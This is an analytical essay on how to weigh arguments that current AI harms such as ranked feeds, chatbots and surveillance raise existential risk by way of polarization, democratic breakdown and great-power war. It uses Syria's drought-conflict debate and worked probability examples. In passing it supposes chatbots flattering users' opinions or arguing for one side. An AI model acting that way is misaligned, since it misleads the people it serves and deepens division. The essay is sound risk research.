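# How to evaluate long causal chains from present AI harms to catastrophe

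## What a risk-factor argument claims

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most writing on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns future systems that exceed human abilities and escape human control. A smaller literature starts from harms that AI already causes or contributes to, such as news feeds that promote anger, convincing fake videos, and mass surveillance. The argument is that these harms indirectly make an existential catastrophe more likely, through several steps, by weakening things that help prevent worse events, such as working legislatures and peace between large states.

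Whether a risk-factor argument succeeds depends on quantities that its proponents seldom state. It also depends on evidence from fields outside computing, chiefly research on political polarization and the causes of war.

### Ord's definition and his measure

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious case. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord also included environmental damage so severe that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains" under totalitarian rule. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt over the next two centuries. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that usage varies in borderline cases. A workable definition, close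 to Ord's, is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which nobody can recover.

A risk factor, in Ord's sense, is a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it would be one itself. The idea comes from public health. Epidemiologists sort deaths by cause, such as cancer or heart attack, but they also ask how much illness, across all causes, would vanish if nobody smoked. Ord's standard example is great-power war, a direct armed conflict between states with global military reach, such as the United States, China and Russia. Humanity might well survive such a war, but the war could bring nuclear weapons into use, push governments to develop worse ones, and end the cooperation needed to address other dangers.

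How big is a given factor? In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord imagines a button that makes great-power war impossible for the coming century and changes nothing else. The size of the factor is the amount by which total existential risk falls when someone presses it. To write this down takes one piece of notation. P(B|A), a conditional probability, is the probability of B given that A is the case. If X is an existential catastrophe and f is the level of the factor, then

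size of the factor = P(X | f at its present level) − P(X | f at its minimum)

Ord guesses that preventing great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century. His guess for the total risk is one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points, far more than he assigns to asteroids. These are one person's rough judgements. The formula provides a common unit for comparing a risk factor such as war with a direct threat such as an asteroid.

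The sizes of different risk factors need not add up to the total risk, because factors overlap. Once war has been eliminated, for example, also eliminating international mistrust will reduce the risk by less than it would have alone. Ord also allows that some variables raise the risk over part of their range and lower it over another part.

Thinking in terms of the button also helps avoid a mistake that is easy to make with conditional probabilities. War might be more common among polarized countries because an earlier war polarized them. P(war | polarization) would then be high, but reducing polarization would prevent nothing. A risk-factor argument needs a causal claim about what would happen to B if someone changed A and let everything else follow from that.

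An argument about AI needs a narrower comparison than Ord's. Polarization is much older than the ranked feed, so reducing it to its minimum would also remove a good deal of polarization that AI didn't cause. AI's own contribution is the final risk with the first harm present minus the final risk without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of existential catastrophe this century is 16.7 percent now, and would be 16.6 percent in an otherwise similar world with no AI-ranked feeds or chatbots. Their contribution would be a tenth of a percentage point. Attributing the risk from all polarization to AI would overstate the case, perhaps by a lot.

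### Two published arguments

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) give the fullest account of the pathways in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They wrote some months before the release of ChatGPT, so they mostly discuss search engines, recommender systems (the software that picks what a feed shows), face recognition and synthetic media. They hypothesize that effects of AI already documented by other researchers make known sources of existential risk more dangerous, even without human-level AI.

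They draw the hypothesis as a graph. Current AI stands on the left, the known existential risks stand on the right, and coloured arrows run between them by way of AI's effects on power and information. Three of the routes carry most of the argument:

- Rivalry between states. A race to lead in AI could divert money and attention from other dangers, tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and raise the chance of a great-power war in which someone uses nuclear or biological weapons.
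- Surveillance. Face recognition and predictive policing strengthen governments against their citizens. At the extreme they could help a repressive regime to last indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition.
- The information ecosystem. Feeds tuned to hold attention favour angry and misleading material. A polarized and misinformed public then handles pandemics and climate change badly, and elects representatives who will not compromise on laws against these or any other dangers.

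The evidence for the arrows gets weaker from left to right. Near the start, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite particular events, such as the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, using features of Facebook's feed to gather large groups of like-minded users around the 2016 US election. A few steps later, they claim that public polarization "may be reflected within political institutions", but in that passage they don't estimate how often this happens or how many laws fail because of it.

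None of the arrows in the graph has a number on it. The two authors do compare causes by counting the sources of risk each one affects. Rivalry between states affects five of the six and surveillance only one, so they conclude that rivalry probably deserves more research. They rightly call deductions of this sort "speculative at best", because the count depends on how finely someone divides the risks. Splitting biological risk into natural and engineered pandemics, for example, would change the totals without changing the risks themselves. The authors also deliberately leave out AI's benefits, although they mention that AI helps defenders detect intrusions into computer networks. Even with a sound number on every arrow, then, the graph would give only the total harm, and a decision about AI needs the harm net of the benefits.

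In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) focuses less on separate routes to catastrophe than on how harms combine. She contrasts two hypotheses. In the "decisive" one, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the "accumulative" one, many lesser disruptions weaken society's capacity to recover "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Her model comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect each other. In the model, a disturbance spreads along the connections between the economy, politics and the military, and feedback amplifies it. For instance, governments extend surveillance, citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round. Past some threshold, the whole system tips into a different state.

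She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent hold over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. After years of deepfakes, people no longer trust official information, so governments cannot restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

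Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that no earlier civilization was so tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 went from a regional outbreak to a global emergency. Tight connections explain why a failure would spread quickly and widely, but not why it would be permanent, which her argument also needs. COVID-19 is a poor example of permanent failure, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

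The thresholds are the larger gap. In a note, Kasirzadeh lists what setting one would require, including historical precedents, expert consensus and continual monitoring, but she places the evaluation of thresholds outside the scope of her paper. Yet how much a further increment of misinformation adds to existential risk depends on how close the world is to a threshold. It adds almost nothing if the world is far away, but could add a great deal if it is close. Kasirzadeh describes her use of "existential risk" as causal rather than probabilistic and names quantification as an open problem, so it would be unfair to fault her for not supplying a number. But she closes by saying there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which leaves the probability of both open.

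### Conceivable, real, large

Discussions of these pathways tend to run together three claims that need quite different support.

One claim is that a pathway is conceivable, meaning that somebody can tell a coherent story from the harm to the catastrophe in which no step is impossible. Both papers establish this, which refutes the view that AI could contribute to catastrophe only through a superintelligent machine. But conceivability is easy to show. Robert Wiblin, interviewing Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested that people find stories in which several things go wrong more convincing as they gain detail, although each added detail can only make the story less probable. Ord thought this might be true but was wary of settling an argument by attributing a bias to the other side. Kasirzadeh's MISTER, however, is one illustration of a hypothesis that many other sequences of events would also satisfy,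 so the hypothesis is more probable than any one of them.

A risk-factor argument can also claim that the pathway is real, meaning that at each step, changing the earlier condition changes the probability of the later one in the direction the argument requires. A story cannot show this. It takes experiments, or comparisons across countries and periods that rule out other explanations. The direction can also be uncertain, since alarm about polarization, for example, might lead people to repair their institutions.

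The claim that usually matters for decisions is that the pathway is large, since a real pathway can still add almost nothing to the risk. Ord gives the example of climate change and pandemics. He puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000 per century. If there is a one-in-20 chance of extreme warming, and extreme warming would make this risk ten times as great, the increase is nine in 10,000, and a twentieth of that is less than one in 20,000. The tenfold multiplier adds very little because the original risk is so small. If the same stress raised a one-in-ten risk by only a tenth, which is roughly how Ord thinks climate change might affect the danger from advanced AI, it would add one percentage point. Ord admits that few people have tried to build the strongest case for interacting catastrophes, and that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential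 Risk think climate change adds far more risk in this way than he thinks it does.

People slide easily from "conceivable" to "large" because, when the loss is the whole human future, even a tiny reduction in its probability can look worth more than almost anything else. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen open their paper with a version of that thought. But the calculation still requires a probability, and the fact that somebody can imagine the effect does not provide one. Ord himself calls the risk-factor idea dangerous for a related reason. Almost everything people care about affects existential risk somehow, so anyone can use the concept to justify the work they already wanted to do.

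### The running example

These distinctions are easier to apply to a specific chain, such as one that begins with AI-ranked feeds and chatbots. Contempt for the other party holds users' attention, so the feeds show more of it, while the chatbots flatter users' opinions or argue for one side. Supporters of opposing parties come to dislike and distrust each other more, which political scientists call affective polarization to distinguish it from disagreement over policy. Some people turn to political violence. Others put up with a leader who rigs elections or ignores the courts because the alternative is rule by people they despise. The result is democratic breakdown, the loss of free elections or of effective limits on the government. Facing unrest at home and few checks on its power, the government takes a risk abroad that it would otherwise have avoided, or a rival misjudges what it will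 do. Two great powers go to war. The war escalates, or leaves behind weapons and hatreds that lead to something worse, and humanity never recovers.

The running example combines parts of two papers, neither of which gives the chain in quite this form. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that polarization does harm mainly by paralysing legislatures. In their graph, great-power war arises separately, through rivalry between states. Kasirzadeh puts social division and war in one sequence, but the wars break out amid blackouts and a financial crash, and her feedback loops are hard to fit into any chain.

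This chain is a good one to evaluate because researchers have studied its steps. Experimenters have changed people's feeds and measured the effect on their attitudes, and scholars of conflict have studied for decades how domestic turmoil affects war. The chain also ends in the risk factor that Ord treats as the standard case and has tried to estimate. The route through surveillance to permanent tyranny offers much less to measure, because permanent tyranny has never occurred. However, finding that this chain adds little risk would not be evidence about the surveillance route or the one through bungled responses to pandemics.

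## Write the argument as a chain that can be tested

Told as a story, the running example leaves most of its terms vague. "Polarization" could mean the mood of voters or the conduct of legislators, and the story doesn't specify a country or decade. Readers therefore cannot tell which findings would count against the argument or which would support it most. Much of this can be fixed without new data, by defining the conditions and drawing the arrows between them.

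### From a story to a diagram

Begin with the conditions at the two ends of each arrow. Each needs a definition that lets two people who disagree about the argument look at the same evidence and agree whether the condition holds, or how strongly. For the running example, these would do:

| Condition | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI feeds and chatbots | Hours a week that the average adult spends on AI-ranked feeds and with chatbots | No AI ranking and no chatbots; people spend the time on unranked feeds and television |
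| Affective polarization | How much more warmly people rate their own party than the opposing one, on a scale from 0 to 100 | The gap in ratings without AI feeds and chatbots |
| Political violence | Deaths per year in attacks with a political motive | Deaths per year at the smaller gap |
| Democratic breakdown | The government rigs or cancels a national election, or stops obeying the courts | Elections and courts still bind the government |
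| Great-power war | Fighting between the forces of two great powers that kills at least 1,000 people | No such war, though crises and proxy wars may continue |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | Survival, with recovery from any lesser disaster |

Each of these definitions leaves something out. The party ratings come from surveys of ordinary people, so they don't measure contempt among politicians. Researchers often use a threshold of 1,000 deaths to separate wars from skirmishes, which excludes a border clash that kills 50 soldiers, even if it terrifies both governments. These omissions are tolerable as long as the definition stays the same from one step to the next. Existential catastrophe is harder to measure, because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent and no data set will ever contain an example.

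The next step is to specify the place and the period. Of the United States, China and Russia, only the United States has competitive national elections, so the early steps of the chain have to happen there, and a study of Brazilian or German voters is indirect evidence. The dates must leave time for each condition to follow from the one before it, for example AI use from 2027 to 2036, democratic breakdown by 2046, war by 2056 and catastrophe by 2100. Without dates, it is easy to use the risk of war per decade at one step and the risk of catastrophe per century at the next. Even specialists can be inconsistent about periods. *The Syrian Climate Migration Conflict Nexus*, an annotated bibliography, covers 25 articles on a single drought, which some of them date to 2007–2009 and others to 2006–2011.

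The size of an effect depends on the comparison as much as on the condition. Some people who lose their ranked feed will turn to partisan television, and if television polarizes them nearly as much, the feed's own contribution is small. The comparisons also have to match from one link of the chain to the next. Suppose an experiment finds that ranked feeds widen the gap in party ratings by 2 points, and a study of many countries finds more violence where the gap is 30 points wider. Combining the two results requires assuming that a 2-point increase does a fifteenth of the damage of a 30-point increase, and neither study provides evidence for that.

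The next step is to draw the arrows, including those the story leaves out. With n conditions in time order, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible arrows from an earlier condition to a later one, so the six conditions in the table have 15. The running example uses six: from AI to polarization, from polarization to violence and to breakdown, from violence to war, from breakdown to war, and from war to catastrophe. Leaving out the other nine amounts to claiming that those effects are zero or too small to matter. At least one omission, the arrow from violence to breakdown, looks wrong because a government can use a wave of attacks to justify suspending an election.

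Arguably, a link should also run from breakdown back to violence, since people who can no longer vote a government out may take up arms. The two links then form a loop. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe another loop, in which polarization helps misinformation spread and misinformation deepens polarization. A chain can't contain a loop, but dating the events turns the loop into a chain. For example, violence in 2030 makes breakdown in 2032 more likely, which makes violence in 2034 more likely.

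Some of the missing arrows bypass a step. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw two arrows directly from AI to a source of existential risk, one for the carbon emissions of training large models and one for the malicious design of pathogens. In the running example, AI could raise the chance of war directly, through cyberattacks on military networks, or the chance of breakdown through surveillance. Polarization could also make a catastrophe more likely without a war, by weakening the response to a pandemic. These routes count toward AI's total contribution, but they don't support the chain through polarization and war, so pointing to surveillance doesn't answer an objection to that chain.

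Authors often drop arrows because they expect the effect to be small. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI's effects on cybersecurity might alter relations between states and their citizens, but leave the arrow out because they doubt the effect is large enough to matter. They may be right, but it is better to write down this judgement about size with the others than to make it silently while drawing the diagram.

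The next step is to add common causes to the diagram. A long recession could embitter voters against each other and also tempt a government into a foreign war. Polarization and war would then occur together even if neither affected the other. Including the recession makes it clear that a study of polarization and war has to hold economic conditions constant. The diagram also shows what the study should not hold constant. If polarization leads to war through democratic breakdown, a researcher who compares only countries with equally healthy democracies will remove the effect being studied and may conclude that polarization is harmless.

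Finally, the chain includes the protective effects of the same technology, drawn as arrows with a minus sign. A feed that spreads contempt also spreads videos of officials stuffing ballot boxes and helps opponents of the government organize. A chatbot can talk someone out of believing a false rumour. AI analysis of satellite images might show a nervous government that the troops across the border are only conducting an exercise. These effects act at different steps, so a single discount at the end of the calculation can't replace them.

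Safeguards unrelated to AI, such as independent courts, need different treatment because they change how strong the other arrows are. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) describes a parallel case in which strong institutions can reduce the risk that failed crops and a stagnant economy lead to rebellion. An estimate of an arrow's strength from countries with weak courts will therefore probably be too high for a country with strong courts.

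### How plausible steps fail to connect

A chain can fail even though every step sounds right, most easily when a word changes meaning between steps. Experimenters measure polarization as a gap in survey ratings, and find that some change to a feed widens it. In the next step, "polarization" means party leaders who treat their rivals as criminals and will not concede an election. Both statements may be true, but they are about different things. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen shift the meaning in this way when they suggest that public polarization may carry over into legislatures. The remedy is to split polarization into two conditions joined by an arrow, and to find evidence for that arrow. It might even point the other way, with voters learning their hostility from politicians.

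A step can also hold for individuals but not for countries. When researchers change some people's feeds, everything around those people stays the same, including the politicians, the newspapers and their friends' feeds. Changing the feed for a whole country would change all of these. The national effect could be larger than the experiment suggests if politicians adapt to an angrier audience, or smaller if people who no longer find quarrels online look for them elsewhere, and researchers can't tell which from the experiment alone.

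The effect may also be too small to matter at the next step. Suppose, for illustration, that governments can ignore the courts without consequence only when the gap in party ratings exceeds 70 points, that the gap is now 60, and that feeds add 2. Feeds widen the gap, and a wide enough gap brings breakdown, but the feeds don't cause a breakdown because the gap is still below 70. In practice nobody knows where such a threshold lies, or whether it is sharp. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 100, an extra 2 points would have a 5 percent chance of crossing it. So when the threshold is unknown, the feeds have a small chance of a large effect rather than no effect. Thresholds of this kind do seem to exist in armed conflict. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* describes research in which drought raised the risk of armed conflict in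 vulnerable parts of Africa and Southeast Asia, especially after it passed a critical level.

Correlations cause a subtler failure, because the data for each step can look perfectly good. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If A correlates with B and B correlates with C, most people would expect A to correlate with C. It need not. All that follows is

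r_AC ≥ r_AB·r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

To derive this, rescale all three quantities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then split A and C each into a part that B predicts and a remainder, U or V, that has nothing to do with B:

A = r_AB·B + √(1 − r_AB²)·U

C = r_BC·B + √(1 − r_BC²)·V

The correlation between A and C is the average of their product. B is uncorrelated with both U and V, so the cross terms vanish and

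r_AC = r_AB·r_BC + √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))·r_UV

The correlation between the remainders, r_UV, can be as low as −1, which sets the lower bound on r_AC. If r_AB and r_BC are both 0.6, then r_AC = 0.36 + 0.64·r_UV, which can be as low as −0.28. The simple product, 0.36, is correct only if the remainders are uncorrelated. r_AC is certain to be positive only when r_AB² + r_BC² exceeds 1, so two equal correlations would each have to be above about 0.71. Correlations between social conditions are often much weaker. If both are 0.3, r_AC could be as low as −0.82.

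Suppose that, across countries, use of ranked feeds correlates at 0.6 with polarization, and polarization at 0.6 with political violence. Countries with the heaviest feed use could still be more peaceful, because rich countries have more smartphones and less political violence. Neither that pattern nor the two positive correlations would show whether feeds cause or prevent violence. Wealth belongs in the diagram because it is a common cause of feed use and lower political violence.

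### A chain that scholars have tested: drought and war in Syria

The supposed chain from climate change to the Syrian civil war has much the same structure as the running example. In this account, greenhouse gas emissions make drought more likely, drought ruins crops in Syria's northeast, farmers move to the cities, and their arrival helps set off the 2011 protests, which turn into a war. Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015), in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*, made the account scientifically credible, and politicians such as Barack Obama told versions of it. Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, later examined it step by step and found little to support it. Several of the scholars they criticized replied, and the dispute has continued since.

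Researchers agree that there was a drought but disagree about its cause. In the 2007–08 rainy season, the northeastern town of Qamishli got a quarter of its usual rain and Deir ez-Zor got only 12 percent. Kelley and colleagues found a long-term drying trend across the Fertile Crescent, compared it with climate models, and concluded that human influence had made a drought this severe more than twice as likely. Selby and colleagues objected that only five of the 25 weather stations showed a significant drying trend, and that only one of those five was in Syria. For the region as a whole, the trend is weak or absent before 1999, and a single very dry decade followed.

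Ide (2018) reviewed the dispute in *Climate War in the Middle East* and reported that other recent studies support the drying trend. He considers the step plausible but unproven, which seems fair. Even a firm result would leave some doubt about whether warming caused this drought. If warming doubled the frequency of such droughts, half of them would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell whether this drought was one of them.

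The step from drought to crop failure is fairly well supported, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *Cropland abandonment in the context of drought, economic restructuring, and migration* reports a strong drop in cultivated land in 2008 and 2009, based on satellite images. But farmers faced other problems in the same two years. The government ended fuel subsidies in May 2008, and fuel prices jumped 342 percent overnight. It ended fertilizer subsidies a year later. The American embassy in Damascus blamed the northeast's poor wheat harvest of 2008 mostly on a late frost. Selby and colleagues add that most of the region's wheat grew on irrigated land, which depends less on rain than on the price of diesel for the pumps. They infer that the loss of subsidies hurt farmers more than the drought did. Losing the subsidies could also have made the drought worse for farmers, since those who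 cannot afford to pump water depend more on rain.

The next step, from crop failure to migration, holds only on a much smaller scale than first claimed. Kelley and colleagues wrote that the drought had displaced as many as 1.5 million people. Selby and colleagues traced the number to one humanitarian news report, which cited one Syrian official. They think the official probably meant the number of people the drought had affected, which the United Nations (UN) put at 1.3 million. If so, the number affected was misreported as the number displaced somewhere between the official and the journals, which inflated the estimate of migration several times over. The UN and the Syrian government usually estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 families had migrated. Ide allows up to 65,000 families, or between 332,000 and 539,000 people, and thinks that more may have left before the war began. In their defense,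 Kelley and colleagues cited a UN document for a figure of 300,000 displaced families, but Ide found no such figure in it.

Even the smaller number should be compared with other migration in Syria. Between 2000 and 2005, well before the drought, about 135,000 rural Syrians moved to the cities each year. Selby and colleagues estimate very roughly that migration from the northeast in 2008 and 2009 accounted for 4 to 12 percent of the growth of Syria's cities between 2003 and 2010, whereas Kelley and colleagues had implied that it was about half. The arrival of some 1.5 million refugees from Iraq was a much bigger change.

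Later research has mostly lowered the estimate of the drought's effect on migration. Lund University's *War, Not Drought, Reason for Mass Migration From Syria* summarizes a study of four northeastern provinces in which Pinar Dinc and Lina Eklund combined interviews with satellite images. They concluded that farmers had ways of adapting to the drought and left their land only when war broke out. Von der Kammer wrote a policy brief with Dinc and Eklund on the whole chain, *The Drought–Migration–Conflict Nexus* (2025), for UNU-INWEH, a UN University institute. The institute's announcement of the brief describes migration before the war as mainly internal and temporary, and notes that by 2010 farmers were again cultivating about 90 percent of farmable land. That is strong evidence against a lasting collapse of agriculture, but weaker evidence about migration, because satellite images can't distinguish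 a family that stayed from one that sent two sons to work in the city and kept planting its fields.

The step from migration to war has the least support. Kelley and colleagues studied rainfall carefully, but for this step they relied on secondary and journalistic sources and quoted one displaced farmer. Selby and colleagues looked for signs that migrants had taken part in the early protests. One of the team, Christiane Fröhlich, conducted 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan, and only one interview included a report that migrants from the northeast had been involved. Other interviewees recalled that the migrants left when the demonstrations began. In March 2011, notables in Dara'a, the town where most accounts place the start of the uprising, gave the president's envoy 13 demands on matters such as political freedom, land sales and the price of fuel, but none about drought or migrants.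 The climatologist's map also shows that Dara'a had close to average rainfall during the drought.

Peter Gleick, an early proponent of the link, replied that so few interviews have no scientific validity. They cannot show what share of migrants protested, but the link's proponents had offered even less evidence. Ide sees a better way to defend the step. The migrants might have added to unrest without joining it, by competing for jobs and straining public services until longer-settled residents lost patience. He calls this possible but notes that little is known about it.

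Ash and Obradovich (2020), in *Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset*, provide the best evidence for such an effect. Across Syria, they found more protest in the regions that the drought had hit less severely, which is what one would expect if people left the dry regions and unrest rose where they settled. They then used the brightness of lights at night as a stand-in for population, and found that in Sunni Arab areas, places that grew brighter between 2005 and 2010 had a higher risk of protest. This supports the step only weakly, because Iraqi refugees, ordinary migration and economic growth would also have made towns brighter.

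Hendrix (2017), in *A comment on "climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited"*, raises a different kind of objection by pointing out that the same drought hit Jordan, Lebanon and Cyprus without setting off widespread violence. RUSI's *The Syrian Revolution*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, asks why the uprising came in 2011 when Syria had suffered droughts for decades. Both observations show that drought is not enough to cause a war, but it could still raise the probability of one. If a drought raised a country's chance of civil war from 2 to 4 percent, most countries with a drought would still have peace. Four countries are too few to tell such a doubling from no effect, so Hendrix puts more trust in statistical studies of hundreds or thousands of cases.

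Selby and colleagues list four things people have meant when they blamed the Syrian war on the climate: that it was the final spark, the main cause, a significant contributor, or a contributor of unknown significance. Within a few pages, Kelley and colleagues use language that fits several of these. There is no good evidence for the first three. The fourth survives because no evidence could refute it, but it doesn't specify how much the drought raised the chance of war.

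## Calculate what the first harm adds to the final risk

Drawing the chain shows which conditions matter. Calculating how much a change in the first harm changes the final risk also requires a number for each step and a rule for combining the numbers. The rule is simple if every condition is either present or absent and depends only on the one before it. Real chains violate these assumptions, but the simple case makes it easier to see how each violation changes the answer.

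### Multiply the differences

Take two neighbouring conditions, B and C. C can happen with or without B, so its probability has two parts:

P(C) = P(C|B)·P(B) + P(C|not B)·(1 − P(B))

Collecting the terms that contain P(B) gives

P(C) = P(C|not B) + d·P(B), where d = P(C|B) − P(C|not B)

The quantity d is the risk difference, the amount by which B changes the probability of C. Like the effect of Ord's button, it has to be causal. If AI changes P(B) by some amount, P(C) changes by d times that amount. That change is the starting point for the next step, where the same reasoning applies. For a chain of n steps, then,

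contribution = (change in the first condition) × d₂ × d₃ × … × dₙ

*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) proves this for yes-or-no chains of any length. The proof assumes that each condition affects later ones only through the next, and that no outside cause distorts the comparison at any step. Data can contradict these assumptions. For example, among countries whose democracies have broken down, knowing which were polarized beforehand should not help predict which will go to war. If it does help, at least one assumption is false, but the assumptions may be false even if it doesn't.

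If the same independence holds, positive correlations at each step are enough to show that the first harm raises the final risk. The correlations alone are not enough. Eells and Sober (1983), in *Probabilistic causality and the question of transitivity*, proved that if A makes B more likely and B makes C more likely, then A makes C more likely, as long as A makes no further difference to C once B is settled.

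Here is an invented example, which leaves out political violence to keep the chain in a single line. AI feeds and chatbots raise the chance of high polarization from 0.50 to 0.55. The chance of democratic breakdown is 0.06 with high polarization and 0.03 without it. The chance of great-power war is 0.20 after a breakdown and 0.10 otherwise, and the chance of existential catastrophe is 0.03 with a war and 0.01 without one. Then

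contribution = 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.000003

or 3 in a million. Working out the probability of every condition twice, once with AI and once without, gives the same answer:

| Condition | With AI feeds and chatbots | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High polarization | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Democratic breakdown | 0.0465 | 0.0450 | 0.0015 |
| Great-power war | 0.10465 | 0.10450 | 0.00015 |
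| Existential catastrophe | 0.012093 | 0.012090 | 0.000003 |

The result is small, even though polarization doubles the chance of breakdown, breakdown doubles the chance of war, and war triples the chance of catastrophe, because breakdown is unlikely even in a polarized country and most of the risk of war comes from other causes. Each step passes on only a fraction of the change it receives. Ten steps with risk differences of 0.5 would pass on less than a thousandth of the original change, although the final risk could still be high for other reasons.

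### How likely the whole story is

Many people would multiply a different set of numbers:

0.55 × 0.06 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.000198

In a world with AI feeds, the probability that high polarization, breakdown, war and catastrophe all occur is about 2 in 10,000, which is 66 times what the feeds add to the risk of catastrophe.

The factor of 66 comes from multiplying four shares. AI accounts for 0.05 of the 0.55 chance of high polarization, or one eleventh. Polarization accounts for half of the 0.06 chance of breakdown, breakdown for half of the 0.20 chance of war, and war for two thirds of the 0.03 chance of catastrophe. The product of these shares is 1/66. If no condition ever prevents the next one, then in 65 of every 66 cases where every step in the chain occurs, the catastrophe would have happened without AI.

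Subtracting the probability of the same story without AI still gives too large an answer. Replacing 0.55 with 0.50 lowers the product to 0.000180, so the difference is 18 in a million, which is six times too large. The subtraction leaves out the catastrophes that would happen even when polarization is low, because democracies can still break down and great powers can still fight.

Leaving out what happens when a condition fails is an old mistake. In 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell multiplied an endless series of probabilities, each the probability that the statement before it was true, and concluded that the result should be zero. Hans Reichenbach wrote to him that each statement could still be true if the next one was false, and Russell conceded the error.

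The probability of the story still sets an upper limit on what the first harm adds to the final risk, if the story is a single chain in which each condition makes the next more likely. That limit is only as accurate as the estimates behind it, and people who break a story into many stages often underestimate the product of the stages' probabilities, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

If the story did come true, whether AI had caused it would be a further question. Dawid and colleagues imagine a medicine that raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. If the medicine helps one child in three and harms none, there is a 50 percent chance that it helped Ann. If it helps two children in three and harms the third, it certainly helped her. A trial can't distinguish these possibilities. Even a long series of intermediate observations,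 all positive, might raise the lower limit on the chance that it helped her only from 50 to 58 percent. Likewise, seeing polarization, breakdown and war follow one another would not be enough to know that AI was responsible.

### Side routes and common causes

An effect that bypasses a step in the chain can be larger than the effect that passes through it. Polarization might raise the chance of war without any breakdown of democracy, for instance because a rival expects a divided country not to fight. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) divides a total effect into an indirect part, which passes through the intermediate step, and a direct part, which doesn't. In the invented example, polarization's indirect effect on war is 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.3 percentage points. If the direct effect is one percentage point, the total is 1.3 points, and AI's contribution to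 the risk of catastrophe rises from 3 to 13 in a million.

The direct effect could also reduce the risk, since a divided legislature may refuse to authorize a war. A direct effect of −0.3 percentage points would cancel the chain's added risk, even though every step in the chain was real.

Adding the two effects is correct only if the direct effect is the same whether or not democracy has broken down. Suppose instead that polarization makes war more likely only after a breakdown, raising the chance of war from 0.20 to 0.30. The probability of war is then 0.94 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.112 with high polarization, and 0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.103 without it. The difference is 0.009, three times the original 0.003, so the contribution is 9 in a million.

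With several parallel paths, the approximate rule is to multiply along each path and add the products. The sum is slightly too high because the paths overlap. Suppose that breakdown alone would raise the chance of war from 10 to 20 percent, and that political violence alone would do the same. If they act independently, together they raise it to about 29 percent instead of 30, because some wars would have started for either reason. This correction hardly matters when the effects are as small as those in the example.

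Many weak paths do not necessarily make a strong argument. It would take over 3,300 paths that each contributed 3 in a million to add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. A dozen paths add little unless at least one is much stronger or they strengthen each other.

A common cause can make a chain look sound even when one of its links is not causal. Suppose that a severe recession raises the chance of war from 5 to 35 percent and that democratic breakdown has no effect on war. Suppose also that half of breakdowns occur during recessions, but only a sixth of the periods without a breakdown are recessions. War will then follow 20 percent of breakdowns and 10 percent of the other periods. These figures match those in the invented example, but here the causal risk difference is zero, and so is the contribution. Holding economic conditions constant would reveal this, but that method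 works only for common causes that somebody has thought of and measured.

### Feedback loops and thresholds

In the loop between polarization and misinformation, suppose that each extra point of polarization leads to g more points after one trip around. Engineers call g the loop gain. An initial effect e then grows to

e + g·e + g²·e + … = e/(1 − g)

as long as g lies between −1 and 1. With a gain of 0.5, AI's effect on the chance of high polarization doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points, and its contribution to catastrophe doubles to 6 in a million. With a gain of 0.9, both grow tenfold. The chance of high polarization then goes from 0.50 to 1, where it can rise no further, so no loop at this step, however strong, can push the contribution above 30 in a million. A loop further along the chain has more room, because breakdown and war start from lower probabilities.

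If alarm about polarization leads people to resist it, the gain is negative, and a gain of −0.5 shrinks the effect by a third. At a gain of 1 or more, the effect keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

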